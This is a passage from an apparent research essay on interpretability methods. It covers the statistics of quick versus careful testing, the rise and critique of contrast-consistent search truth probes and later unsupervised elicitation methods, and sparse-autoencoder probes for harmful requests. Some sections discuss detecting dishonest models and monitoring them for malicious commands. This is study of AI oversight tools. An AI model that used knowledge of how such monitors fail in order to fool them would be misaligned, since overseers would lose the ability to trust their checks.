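Rosenstock and colleagues found that some period of disagreement was necessary in all the models they discuss, but they think there are better ways to protect it than withholding good data. Some researchers can keep exploring a method that looks worse, or the field can require more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Zollman has become cautious about simple lessons, and in a handbook chapter (2025) he describes the relationship between a network's structure and its members' beliefs as "quite complex".

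Alignment research plausibly meets some of the difficult conditions, because few teams work on any one method and many experiments are small. But the results aren't always close. Simple probes beat SAE probes in most comparisons across 113 tasks, which is unlikely to be bad luck. SAE supporters have a better argument if they say, as Gao does, that the comparison measured the wrong thing.

Later research has also cast doubt on Zollman's main historical example. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, because his staining method was unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. According to the usual account, his study persuaded doctors to abandon the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium is the main cause. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking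 the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the ten years before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the idea. So the rapid spread of his result can't have been the main reason they abandoned it, and the three philosophers suspect that other examples of such harm will be hard to find.

In their account, early researchers who thought bacteria caused ulcers blamed the wrong bacteria. One of them, Edward Rosenow, blamed infections around the mouth and recommended removing the infected tissue by surgery. Others couldn't reproduce his results, and the treatment was dangerous and impractical. These were good reasons to reject Rosenow's theory, but not the general idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Radomski and colleagues also point to reasons unrelated to failed tests, including the success of treatments that reduced stomach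 acid. The correct idea therefore lost support partly because its early versions were wrong and partly because a rival seemed more useful at the time.

### Three settings or eleven

Bad luck can also mislead a team that shares nothing with others. Suppose a method beats its baseline in 60% of the settings (combinations of model, dataset and task) where people might use it. A team tries the method in a few randomly chosen settings and drops it unless it wins most of them. With three settings, the team drops the method if it wins one or none. The chance of this is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4², or about 35%. With eleven settings, the chance is still about 25%.

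The error falls slowly because 60% is close to half. The team would need roughly 40 settings to bring it down to 10% and about 65 to reach 5%. When the method's advantage is larger, small tests are wrong much less often.

| Share of all settings the method wins | Wrongly dropped after three settings | Wrongly dropped after eleven settings |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 25% |
| 75% | 16% | 3% |
| 90% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |

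So three settings are enough to detect a method that is nearly always better, but not one that is slightly better. A small advantage can still matter, because researchers may improve the method later. The first version of a good idea is likely to have only a small advantage, since nobody has had time to tune it, while the baseline may have had years of work.

A method that wins only 40% of settings has a 35% chance of passing the test with three settings, the same as a good method's chance of failing it. But a wrongly kept method usually faces further tests, while a wrongly dropped one rarely does. If each method must pass two separate rounds of three settings, with no second chance after a failure, only 12% of bad methods get through, but 58% of good ones are discarded.

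Real experiments are often less informative than these figures suggest, because their settings aren't independent. A badly trained SAE tested on eleven datasets may lose on all of them for the same reason. Testing it on more datasets would add little, but a second SAE trained by someone else could show whether the first was the problem.

### What patience costs

The pragmatists at DeepMind write that they can't rule out ambitious interpretability succeeding with more time and investment. But they argue that researchers who spend another year on one idea can't spend that year on others. One longtime critic complained under their post that reverse-engineering had dominated interpretability for years, and called the disappointing outcome foreseeable. If the critic is right, the field has already lost a lot by staying with one approach for so long, though nobody can say what the same people would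 have discovered elsewhere.

The earlier example shows how many good ideas quick verdicts can discard. Suppose a field can run 66 experiments, and half of its candidate methods are good, meaning they win in 60% of settings, while the other half win in 40%. The field can test 22 methods in three settings each, or six methods in eleven settings each.

| Average result | 22 methods, three settings each | Six methods, eleven settings each |
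|---|---|---|
| Good methods kept | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Good methods wrongly dropped | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Bad methods wrongly kept | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Good methods never tested | 0 | 8 |

Quick testing wrongly drops about four good methods, but careful testing leaves eight untested. The field ends up with three times as many good methods if it tests quickly, even though each verdict is less reliable. Of the methods kept after quick testing, 65% are good, compared with 75% after careful testing.

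This favours the pragmatists only if researchers have more plausible ideas than they can test. If they had only six, testing each eleven times would preserve more of the good ones and leave nothing untested. The calculation also treats all good methods as equally valuable. Gao's case for patience depends on rejecting that assumption, because he thinks a full understanding of neural networks would be worth far more than another useful detector. The pragmatists can accept that and still ask how likely he is to succeed before the most capable systems arrive.

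## Unsupervised truth probes: an early success overturned within a year

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding out what a language model takes to be true without asking it and without human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues published it with encouraging results in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022). A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that CCS finds whatever stands out most in the data, which may have nothing to do with truth. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind and had hoped to use the method. Other researchers have since revived the general approach, providing some evidence on whether it was rejected too soon.

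### Looking for truth without labels

A model can output a falsehood even when its activations contain the right answer. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make errors that the raters can't spot. In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting the right answer out of such a model "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

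Safety researchers care most about questions that people can't answer. These questions have no labels, which limits the obvious approach of training a linear probe on statements that people have marked true or false. Such a probe might also learn what people believe instead of what the model represents as true, and nobody could tell from the labelled examples, because the two agree on them.

Burns and colleagues tried to use logical consistency instead of labels. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The researchers expected few features inside a model other than truth to follow this rule, so they searched the activations for one that did.

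### How CCS works

The researchers write out a yes-or-no question with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and call the two texts a contrast pair. They run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token of each.

The two sets of activations differ in two obvious ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. The researchers are interested only in the second difference, so they try to remove the first through normalisation. They average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts.

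A linear probe then converts each normalised list of activations into a probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence, meaning that at least one probability is close to zero.

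Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text about cats a probability p⁺ of 0.9 and the "No" text a probability p⁻ of 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. To get an answer, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The result is 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "yes".

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
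|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same perfect loss. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it can't tell which group is "yes". When Burns and colleagues scored the method, they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test data. They also described a way to choose the assignment without labels, using statements joined with "and". *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, later used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

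### The results of December 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets covering tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and choosing the right ending for a story. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with equal numbers of each answer, and phrased the questions in about nine ways.

Their baseline was to prompt the model directly and take the more probable answer. Models are often biased towards one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers calibrated the baseline by shifting its threshold until it gave each answer half the time. They also trained an ordinary probe with labels to serve as a ceiling.

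| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Across five models, CCS beat prompting by an average of four points and closed about a quarter of the gap to the probe trained with labels. The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its makers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much as prompting's when the wording of the questions changed. But most of the four-point gain came from T5. The gain on the other four models averaged less than two points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than prompting.

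CCS also appeared to have found something more general than a quirk of its training data. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly higher than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

However, CCS was supposed to find knowledge that differs from what a model outputs, and high accuracy on ordinary questions isn't much evidence that it does. In a more direct test, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to try to make the model imitate the mistakes. Most of the models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

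This result is weaker than it looks. CCS was robust to the trick only when applied to the encoder, the half of the network that processes the question. When it was applied to the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The researchers also noted that correctly answered examples had a similar effect on the model, so the extra text may have disrupted the model just because it was unusual. They did not test CCS on a model that lies, because they knew of no suitable test, but they recommended doing so in future work.

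### The re-examinations of 2023

Other people questioned the interpretation almost immediately. Farquhar and colleagues credit R. Huben with suggesting, in the same month, that a model able to play many roles could contain many truth-like features. The feature CCS found might then represent what some character believes.

In March 2023, three months after the proposal, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger published the first substantial independent test. He reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J and added a baseline that the original study lacked, a probe with random weights. These untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. The scoring rule partly explains this result. If a probe gets most answers wrong, the rule swaps "yes" and "no", so no probe can score below 50%.

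CCS still did much better than the random probes. One of its inventors pointed out in reply to Roger that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth. The random probes made CCS look less remarkable, but they didn't show that it had failed.

Roger's next experiment was more damaging. He found a CCS probe, then forced CCS to look for another in a direction at right angles to the first, so that it could use none of the same information, and repeated this twenty times. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could check them all and pick the right one. Twenty directions, which can also be combined, are a lot to check. One of CCS's inventors replied that they might all sort statements in the same way, in which case it wouldn't matter which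 one researchers used. That may well be true on ordinary questions, but the directions could disagree on questions where the model has better information than people, which are the questions that would need a truth probe.

Roger also checked the loss on new data. A probe that answers 0.4 to everything has a loss of (0.4 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.2, and the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than that. They often violated the logic of negation by being very confident that both halves of a pair were true, or that both were false, so their accuracy couldn't have come from obeying it.

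In May Scott Emmons asked which part of the method accounted for its accuracy. Principal component analysis (PCA), an old statistical technique, finds the direction in which data varies most. Burns and colleagues had applied it to the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair, without the CCS loss, and got 70.1% accuracy. Another simple clustering method got 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Burns and colleagues had presented these results as a sign that truth is easy to find in a model's activations. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs, rather than the new loss, explained nearly all of the success.

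He also showed why PCA does so well, crediting the idea to Nora Belrose. If x and y are a direction's scores for the two halves of a pair, normalisation makes their averages zero, and the variance of the difference is

Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when x and y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So PCA looks for roughly the properties that CCS was designed to look for. This is a partial defence of the original idea, though it leaves little reason to use the special loss.

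Three more studies that year found problems with CCS under particular conditions. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann showed in mid-2023 that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that it finds truth. Bashkansky and colleagues investigated why CCS does poorly on models that write text one token at a time, as today's chatbots do. In August, Angsten and Hays showed that CCS can fail when one answer is much more common than the other (*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, 2023).

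Imbalance might matter because of the normalisation. If the right answer to every question in the training data is "no", every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes the effect of the word "Yes", but it also removes whatever all the false texts have in common. The original experiments always used balanced data, so this problem couldn't appear. Assembling a balanced dataset also requires knowing the answers, and CCS was supposed to work without them.

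Some researchers were still trying to improve the method. Fry, Fallows and colleagues tried a different loss in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* and tentatively reported higher accuracy. However, the probes trained with this loss gave probabilities close to 0.5, which are hard to interpret as the model's confidence that a statement is true.

### Why any classification can reach zero loss

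Farquhar and colleagues went further and proved that the CCS loss can't identify truth by itself. Take any rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to questions, however silly. For example, let h = 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and h = 0 if it contains an odd number. Now imagine a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its consistency term is

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

and its confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also zero, since either h or 1 − h is 0. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe answers "yes" with complete confidence and perfect consistency. It has the lowest possible loss, and it knows nothing about cats.

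The argument works because the loss compares only the two halves of each pair, not the answers to different questions. Any combination of answers across questions therefore satisfies the loss, as long as the probe gives the opposite answer for each negated text.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any classification, replacing the probe's output p with 1 − p on the questions where the two disagree gives a new probe that produces the chosen classification with exactly the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved this for a slightly corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

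The theorems show only that these probes exist in principle, as the researchers acknowledge. A linear probe can't necessarily count letters, and even if one could, training might never find it. But the proofs do remove the original reason for expecting CCS to find truth. If it does find truth, the cause must be something else, such as the contrast pairs, the wording of the questions or the tendency of training to settle on prominent features. Experiments are needed to show whether that happens reliably.

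### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In the best-known experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They added the same word, either "banana" or "shed", chosen at random, to the end of both texts in each contrast pair. The task was still to say whether the review was positive. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

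The unsupervised methods did well without the extra words. Adding the words cut accuracy on the reviews to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes identified "banana" or "shed" with 100% accuracy. PCA and k-means, which sorts data into clusters, also mostly learned the word.

The methods didn't fail in every test. On a dataset about topics, PCA and k-means still found the right answers, and CCS had mixed results. Distractions had less effect on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Burns and colleagues had also used only the probe with the lowest loss out of ten, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported every probe. Selecting by loss might have removed some bad probes, but the theorems give no reason to expect it to favour the truthful ones.

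Real data wouldn't have random words added to it, so the researchers also tested a more natural change. They inserted a sentence giving a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This took only one mention of her opinion in Chinchilla and T5, but it took about five in the instruction-trained model. The researchers note that the probes may only have checked whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched, without representing Alice's beliefs at all.

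In a subtler version, the text explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, but it never gave her opinion on the specific question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's answer about companies while doing well on other topics. This mostly did not happen with PCA and k-means, or with the instruction-trained model. The result is the most worrying for the original purpose, but also the least consistent.

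Ordinary changes to the prompt's wording also affected the probes. On a dataset of common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes became more accurate when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally and answer carefully. A probe that read the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions, and if a probe does depend on them, a researcher without labels can't know which wording to trust.

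Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracy would. They took this as further evidence that the consistency condition does little, since they thought PCA ignored it. Emmons's calculation suggests instead that the two methods agree because they search for nearly the same thing. The criticism of CCS holds under either explanation, because both methods picked up the inserted word "banana" instead of the correct answer.

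### How a linear probe could learn the word

One reader of the team's announcement was puzzled by the banana result because the extra word appears in both halves of the pair. A probe that detected "banana" would give both texts a probability of 1, although they contradict each other. Its consistency term would be (1 − 0)² = 1, the highest possible, so training should have steered away from it.

One of the researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of the word and the label:

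| Last label in the text | Extra word | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 1 |
| Negative | Banana | 0 |
| Positive | Shed | 0 |
| Negative | Shed | 1 |

The two members of each pair now get opposite outputs, so the loss is zero. Averaging p⁺ with 1 − p⁻ gives 1 for every review with "banana" and 0 for every review with "shed". This is the probe from the first theorem, except that it uses the extra word instead of the number of letters.

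The combination in the table is an exclusive or (XOR), which a linear probe can't compute from separate features for "positive" and "banana". Suppose "positive" adds a to the probe's score, "banana" adds b, and every text starts from c. The two texts that should score high get a + b + c and c, and the two that should score low get a + c and b + c. Both pairs sum to a + b + 2c, so the first two scores can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it.

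The probe can succeed only if the model has already computed the combination and stored it along a separate direction. The researcher said the model does this, based on pictures of the activations that weren't in the paper. The reader found the claim hard to believe, ran experiments to disprove it, and reported in January 2024 that the claim was right.

This also explains why better normalisation wouldn't easily solve the problem. Normalisation removes the average effect of the label but leaves its combinations with other features, and truth is one of those combinations. "The sentiment is positive" is true if the review is positive and false if it is negative, and the reverse holds for the other label. A step that removed every combination involving the label would remove truth as well as the banana feature.

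It remains unclear how often such odd combinations would be prominent enough to matter in ordinary data. The reader thought researchers might be able to handle a feature like "true according to Alice", but worried about probes in general if models represent huge numbers of arbitrary combinations. The researcher expected that most arbitrary combinations would not stand out. A feature like Alice's opinion seemed to the researcher a much more realistic danger, because predicting what people will write often requires tracking what they believe.

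### The verdict

In a post accompanying their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for carrying out alignment strategies. They were 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. These figures came from a poll of five of the six authors.

The two figures differ because the theorems apply only to the CCS loss, and a later method could use stricter logical conditions. The argument against the whole family is more speculative. A capable model probably represents the beliefs of many people and characters, and those beliefs can be as consistent as its own knowledge, so a method that searches for consistent beliefs could return theirs instead.

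Before CCS, the 2021 report on ELK had already considered the worry that a dishonest system might learn to look consistent. Farquhar and colleagues had hoped that CCS would justify more optimism than that report did, at least outside the worst cases, but they concluded that it didn't.

They also tried to show that CCS could pick up the beliefs of people with a particular political outlook, but the probes were inaccurate and inconsistent. They suggested several reasons, including a model too weak to detect the pattern and a bug in their code. Most remained 90% to 95% confident in their original hypothesis, although one gave 75%. Lakatos discussed how a theory's defenders make excuses of this kind. Here the critics made them, but they at least reported the failure and lowered their confidence.

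A commenter made the more basic objection that Chinchilla learned only to predict human text, so it has no opinions of its own and everything inside it is a simulation of some writer. Any method of searching for its own beliefs would then fail. If so, the experiments show less than they seem to about CCS on an assistant trained to have a stable character. The instruction-trained model's stronger resistance fits this idea, but it was the only such model in the study, and repeating Alice's opinion overcame its resistance.

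The post listed three things that would change its conclusion: evidence that a model stores its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates, a strong logical reason to expect a particular loss to find the model's own knowledge, or an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found. By the last standard, the 2022 results were never evidence for the main claim, because a simulated sensible person would have answered nearly all the questions the same way.

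The post probably redirected a good deal of work. An editor of the forum where it appeared wrote that people had often named CCS among the biggest recent advances, and that dozens had wanted to start researching it.

### Repairs and a revival

Work on CCS continued. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed sorting contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If "banana" texts and "shed" texts form different clusters, normalising them separately should weaken the distraction from those words. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS so that researchers can calculate its solution exactly, without gradual training, and found that it performed similarly to the original. The exact solution makes the method easier to understand, but it doesn't answer the objection that the most prominent consistent feature may not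 be truth.

A later unsupervised method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), had more success. Wen and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Like CCS, it uses no human labels and relies on consistency, but it doesn't train a probe. It searches for true-or-false labels for a whole dataset that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Researchers can then train the model on those labels. For small training sets, the results matched training on correct human labels, whereas CCS fell more than twelve points short of a probe trained with labels.

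ICM is stricter than CCS because its labels must fit together across questions, so a rule based on random words or the number of letters should do badly. But a consistent person's opinions also fit together. If the model has learned how Alice thinks, her answers could predict one another very well, including the wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues had expected future methods to overcome the problem with random words but still be vulnerable to mistaking a person's opinions for the truth.

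### The stress tests of February 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this family of methods under conditions they expect in real use. Fabien Roger, who had re-examined CCS in 2023, was a co-author. They also tested easy-to-hard methods, in which researchers train on simple questions with known answers and hope the result carries over to hard ones. In their version, they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

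Instead of running ICM itself, they used a substitute that takes less compute. They asked a model to label examples, put those labels into the next prompt as examples to follow, and repeated this several times. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's. The other methods they tested included CCS, PCA and several combinations, all on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

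The first test introduced a feature more prominent than truth. The researchers took school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a sentence in which a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense usually lowered it by less than two. This fits the idea that the methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the model.

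The problem also appeared without any planted distraction. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exception was groups of PCA probes voting together. But when the prompt asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, those groups tracked general toxicity at least as closely as explicitness, and only the substitute for ICM followed the instruction.

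The second challenge was unbalanced data, which is unavoidable if the goal is to catch rare misbehaviour. Each method had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Its score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use them, scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

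The results on mathematics partly contradicted the theory. When all the training solutions were wrong, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with balanced data, although normalisation should have removed the information they needed. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues called this surprising. When all the solutions were right, both methods did much worse, as expected. So the argument about normalisation shows that imbalance can do harm, but not when it will.

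The third challenge was questions without a factual answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, hoping for confident scores on the mathematics and middling scores on the politics. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% means a method was equally confident about both. Every method that wasn't given correct labels stayed below 60%, even though some were good at the mathematics. The substitute for ICM classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, and some of the other methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics.

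Combining unsupervised methods with easy questions, or letting many probes vote, sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably across all three challenges. However, the study left out methods that retrain the model, which is where ICM had its best results, and it used models from 2024. Its mixture of mathematics and politics is also artificial, as the paper acknowledges.

They also warn that all methods of this kind are most useful where nobody knows the right answers, so nobody can see when the methods fail. Good scores on ordinary benchmarks could therefore lead people to trust a method that has stopped tracking truth.

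### What the first test missed, and whether the rejection was fair

The December 2022 test covered many models and datasets, but truth was probably the most prominent difference in nearly all of them. Farquhar and colleagues made other differences more prominent by adding a few words to the prompt. One of the models they used, T5, came from the original study, so Burns and colleagues could have run a version of the same experiment before publishing. Their own results also contained warning signs. PCA, which doesn't use the new loss, did nearly as well as CCS, and CCS lost its advantage when applied to UnifiedQA's decoder.

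To expose the problem, the original study needed a case where truth and some other prominent feature gave different answers. Adding more datasets of the same kind wouldn't have exposed it.

The quick rejection of CCS itself looks right. It rested on a proof about the loss as well as failed experiments, so it didn't depend on a few unlucky settings. The later exact solution performed similarly, and the 2026 tests found the same weakness with different models and more realistic data. Canavan and colleagues also tried the cluster-based repair in a smaller experiment and saw no reason to change their conclusions. Researchers still use contrast pairs to prepare data for many probes, and Farquhar and colleagues had expected the pairs to remain useful for interpretability.

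The rejection of the family is harder to judge. ICM shows that a method without labels can do much better than CCS, and researchers might have missed it if they had treated CCS's failure as a reason to abandon all similar methods. The 70% figure allowed for such a result. But ICM succeeded on datasets where the right answer was probably the most coherent one available. Coherent labels may still accurately describe what somebody else believes, and none of the three things that would have changed the critics' minds has clearly happened.

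The obvious next experiment is to run all of ICM, including retraining, on the political statements and the unbalanced command data. If its labels matched the facts and identified the malicious commands, 70% would start to look too pessimistic.

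## Sparse autoencoders: the negative results of 2025

The evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was entirely experimental, whereas the case against CCS included a mathematical proof. The SAE evidence also led to a milder verdict. The two papers that made SAEs popular appeared in September and October 2023. Between January and March 2025, three groups reported that simpler methods beat SAEs on practical tasks, and in March Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving most of its effort away from SAEs. The announcement came about eighteen months after the two papers, which is fairly quick for a method that many groups had adopted.

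### How an SAE works

A language model has to represent far more concepts than any of its layers has neurons. One explanation, called superposition, is that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, spread across many neurons that it shares with other concepts. The directions would overlap, but this would do little harm because only a few concepts come up in any one piece of text. An SAE is meant to recover the separate concepts from the mixed activations.

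It has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few features that are active. In the version used by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the two halves share one table of weights, M:

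c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the list of activations, c is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of M is the direction of one feature. The encoder measures how far the activations point in each direction, adds an offset b, and uses ReLU to replace negative results with zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results.

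Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term measures reconstruction error by adding up the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term encourages sparsity by adding up the feature strengths and multiplying the total by α, a number the researchers choose. A larger α gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

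Suppose a layer has only two activations, x = (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can rebuild x perfectly from the first feature at strength 5, or from the second at strength 3 and the third at strength 4. The sparsity term is 5α in the first case and 7α in the second, so training favours the single feature. The activations measure 5, 3 and 4 along the three directions, and the encoder can reduce these to 5, 0 and 0 by adding offsets of 0, −3 and −4.

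The sparsity term also makes the SAE understate the strength of features. If only the first feature is active, at strength c, the loss is (5 − c)² + αc, which is lowest at c = 5 − α/2 rather than 5. Some later designs, including the ones DeepMind tested, avoid this by penalising the number of active features instead of their total strength.

Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should learn, so they have to work out what each feature means afterward, usually by reading the texts that activate it or by having a language model read them.

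### Why the 2023 papers raised hopes

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models and scored how readable the features were. A larger model described each feature after seeing texts that activated it, then used only that description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. On average, SAE features scored much higher than single neurons or directions from older statistical techniques. Scores varied a lot between features, even among the first five in one layer, where a feature for the number 5 scored 0.57 and one supposedly for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The SAEs' advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one, though the scoring method may partly explain this.

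The researchers also showed that the features affected the model's behavior. They gave it sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the natural next word is "Bob". They then copied in feature strengths from versions of the sentences with Vanessa in place of Bob. This moved the model's predictions towards those for the Vanessa versions, and it took fewer changes than the same procedure with directions from principal component analysis.

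A month later, Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't guess what it represented.

Some features were very specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the text that activated one feature. When the researchers forced this feature to its maximum strength, the model wrote Arabic script. When they replaced the whole layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer normally provides.

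The researchers hoped that people could use such features to monitor a model, or to change its behaviour predictably by strengthening or weakening one of them. Some safety researchers had the much more ambitious hope of making a complete list of what a model represents and searching it for signs of danger.

But these experiments only compared SAE features with neurons and other ways of dividing up activations, and mostly measured how readable the results were. Bricken and colleagues admitted that they had long looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and hadn't found a satisfactory one. None of the experiments compared SAEs with a simpler method on a practical task, so an SAE could do well in all of them and still be no better than a linear probe at detecting a harmful request.

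### Google DeepMind's test

Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation in a layer, so it should be more likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data than a probe that reads only a few meaningful features. They therefore expected SAE probes to outperform ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but not on familiar data. They would also have found a close result encouraging if the SAE probe worked in a substantially different way.

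The probes read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and were trained to detect whether a user wanted something harmful. A request was labelled harmful or harmless regardless of whether the model went along with it. The data comprised 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different collections and disguised harmful requests in ways that didn't appear in training. They also included harmless requests that contained harmful-looking text, so a probe couldn't succeed just by reacting to alarming words.

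The team scored each probe by how reliably it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes that used a single SAE feature were much worse and couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on the validation data, but they were clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar data, where the team had predicted they would do better.

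The researchers suspected that their original SAEs might lack features that matter in chats. They had trained the SAEs on a chat model's activations, but the model was reading general training data instead of its own conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe, and training new ones from scratch on chats worked about equally well. Further variations made no clear difference, even when the team added the probing task's prompts to the SAEs' training data.

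Part of the original failure came from how the team had trained its SAEs, and a hastier test would have made all of it look like a fault of the method. The remaining half of the gap is better evidence against SAEs, because it was still there after several attempts to remove it.

Another experiment showed that the small number of features was only part of the problem. The team trained ordinary probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, which draw on all the active features. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning reduced the second gap to 0.039. The SAEs were discarding information that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar data.

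### What the experiment could and couldn't show

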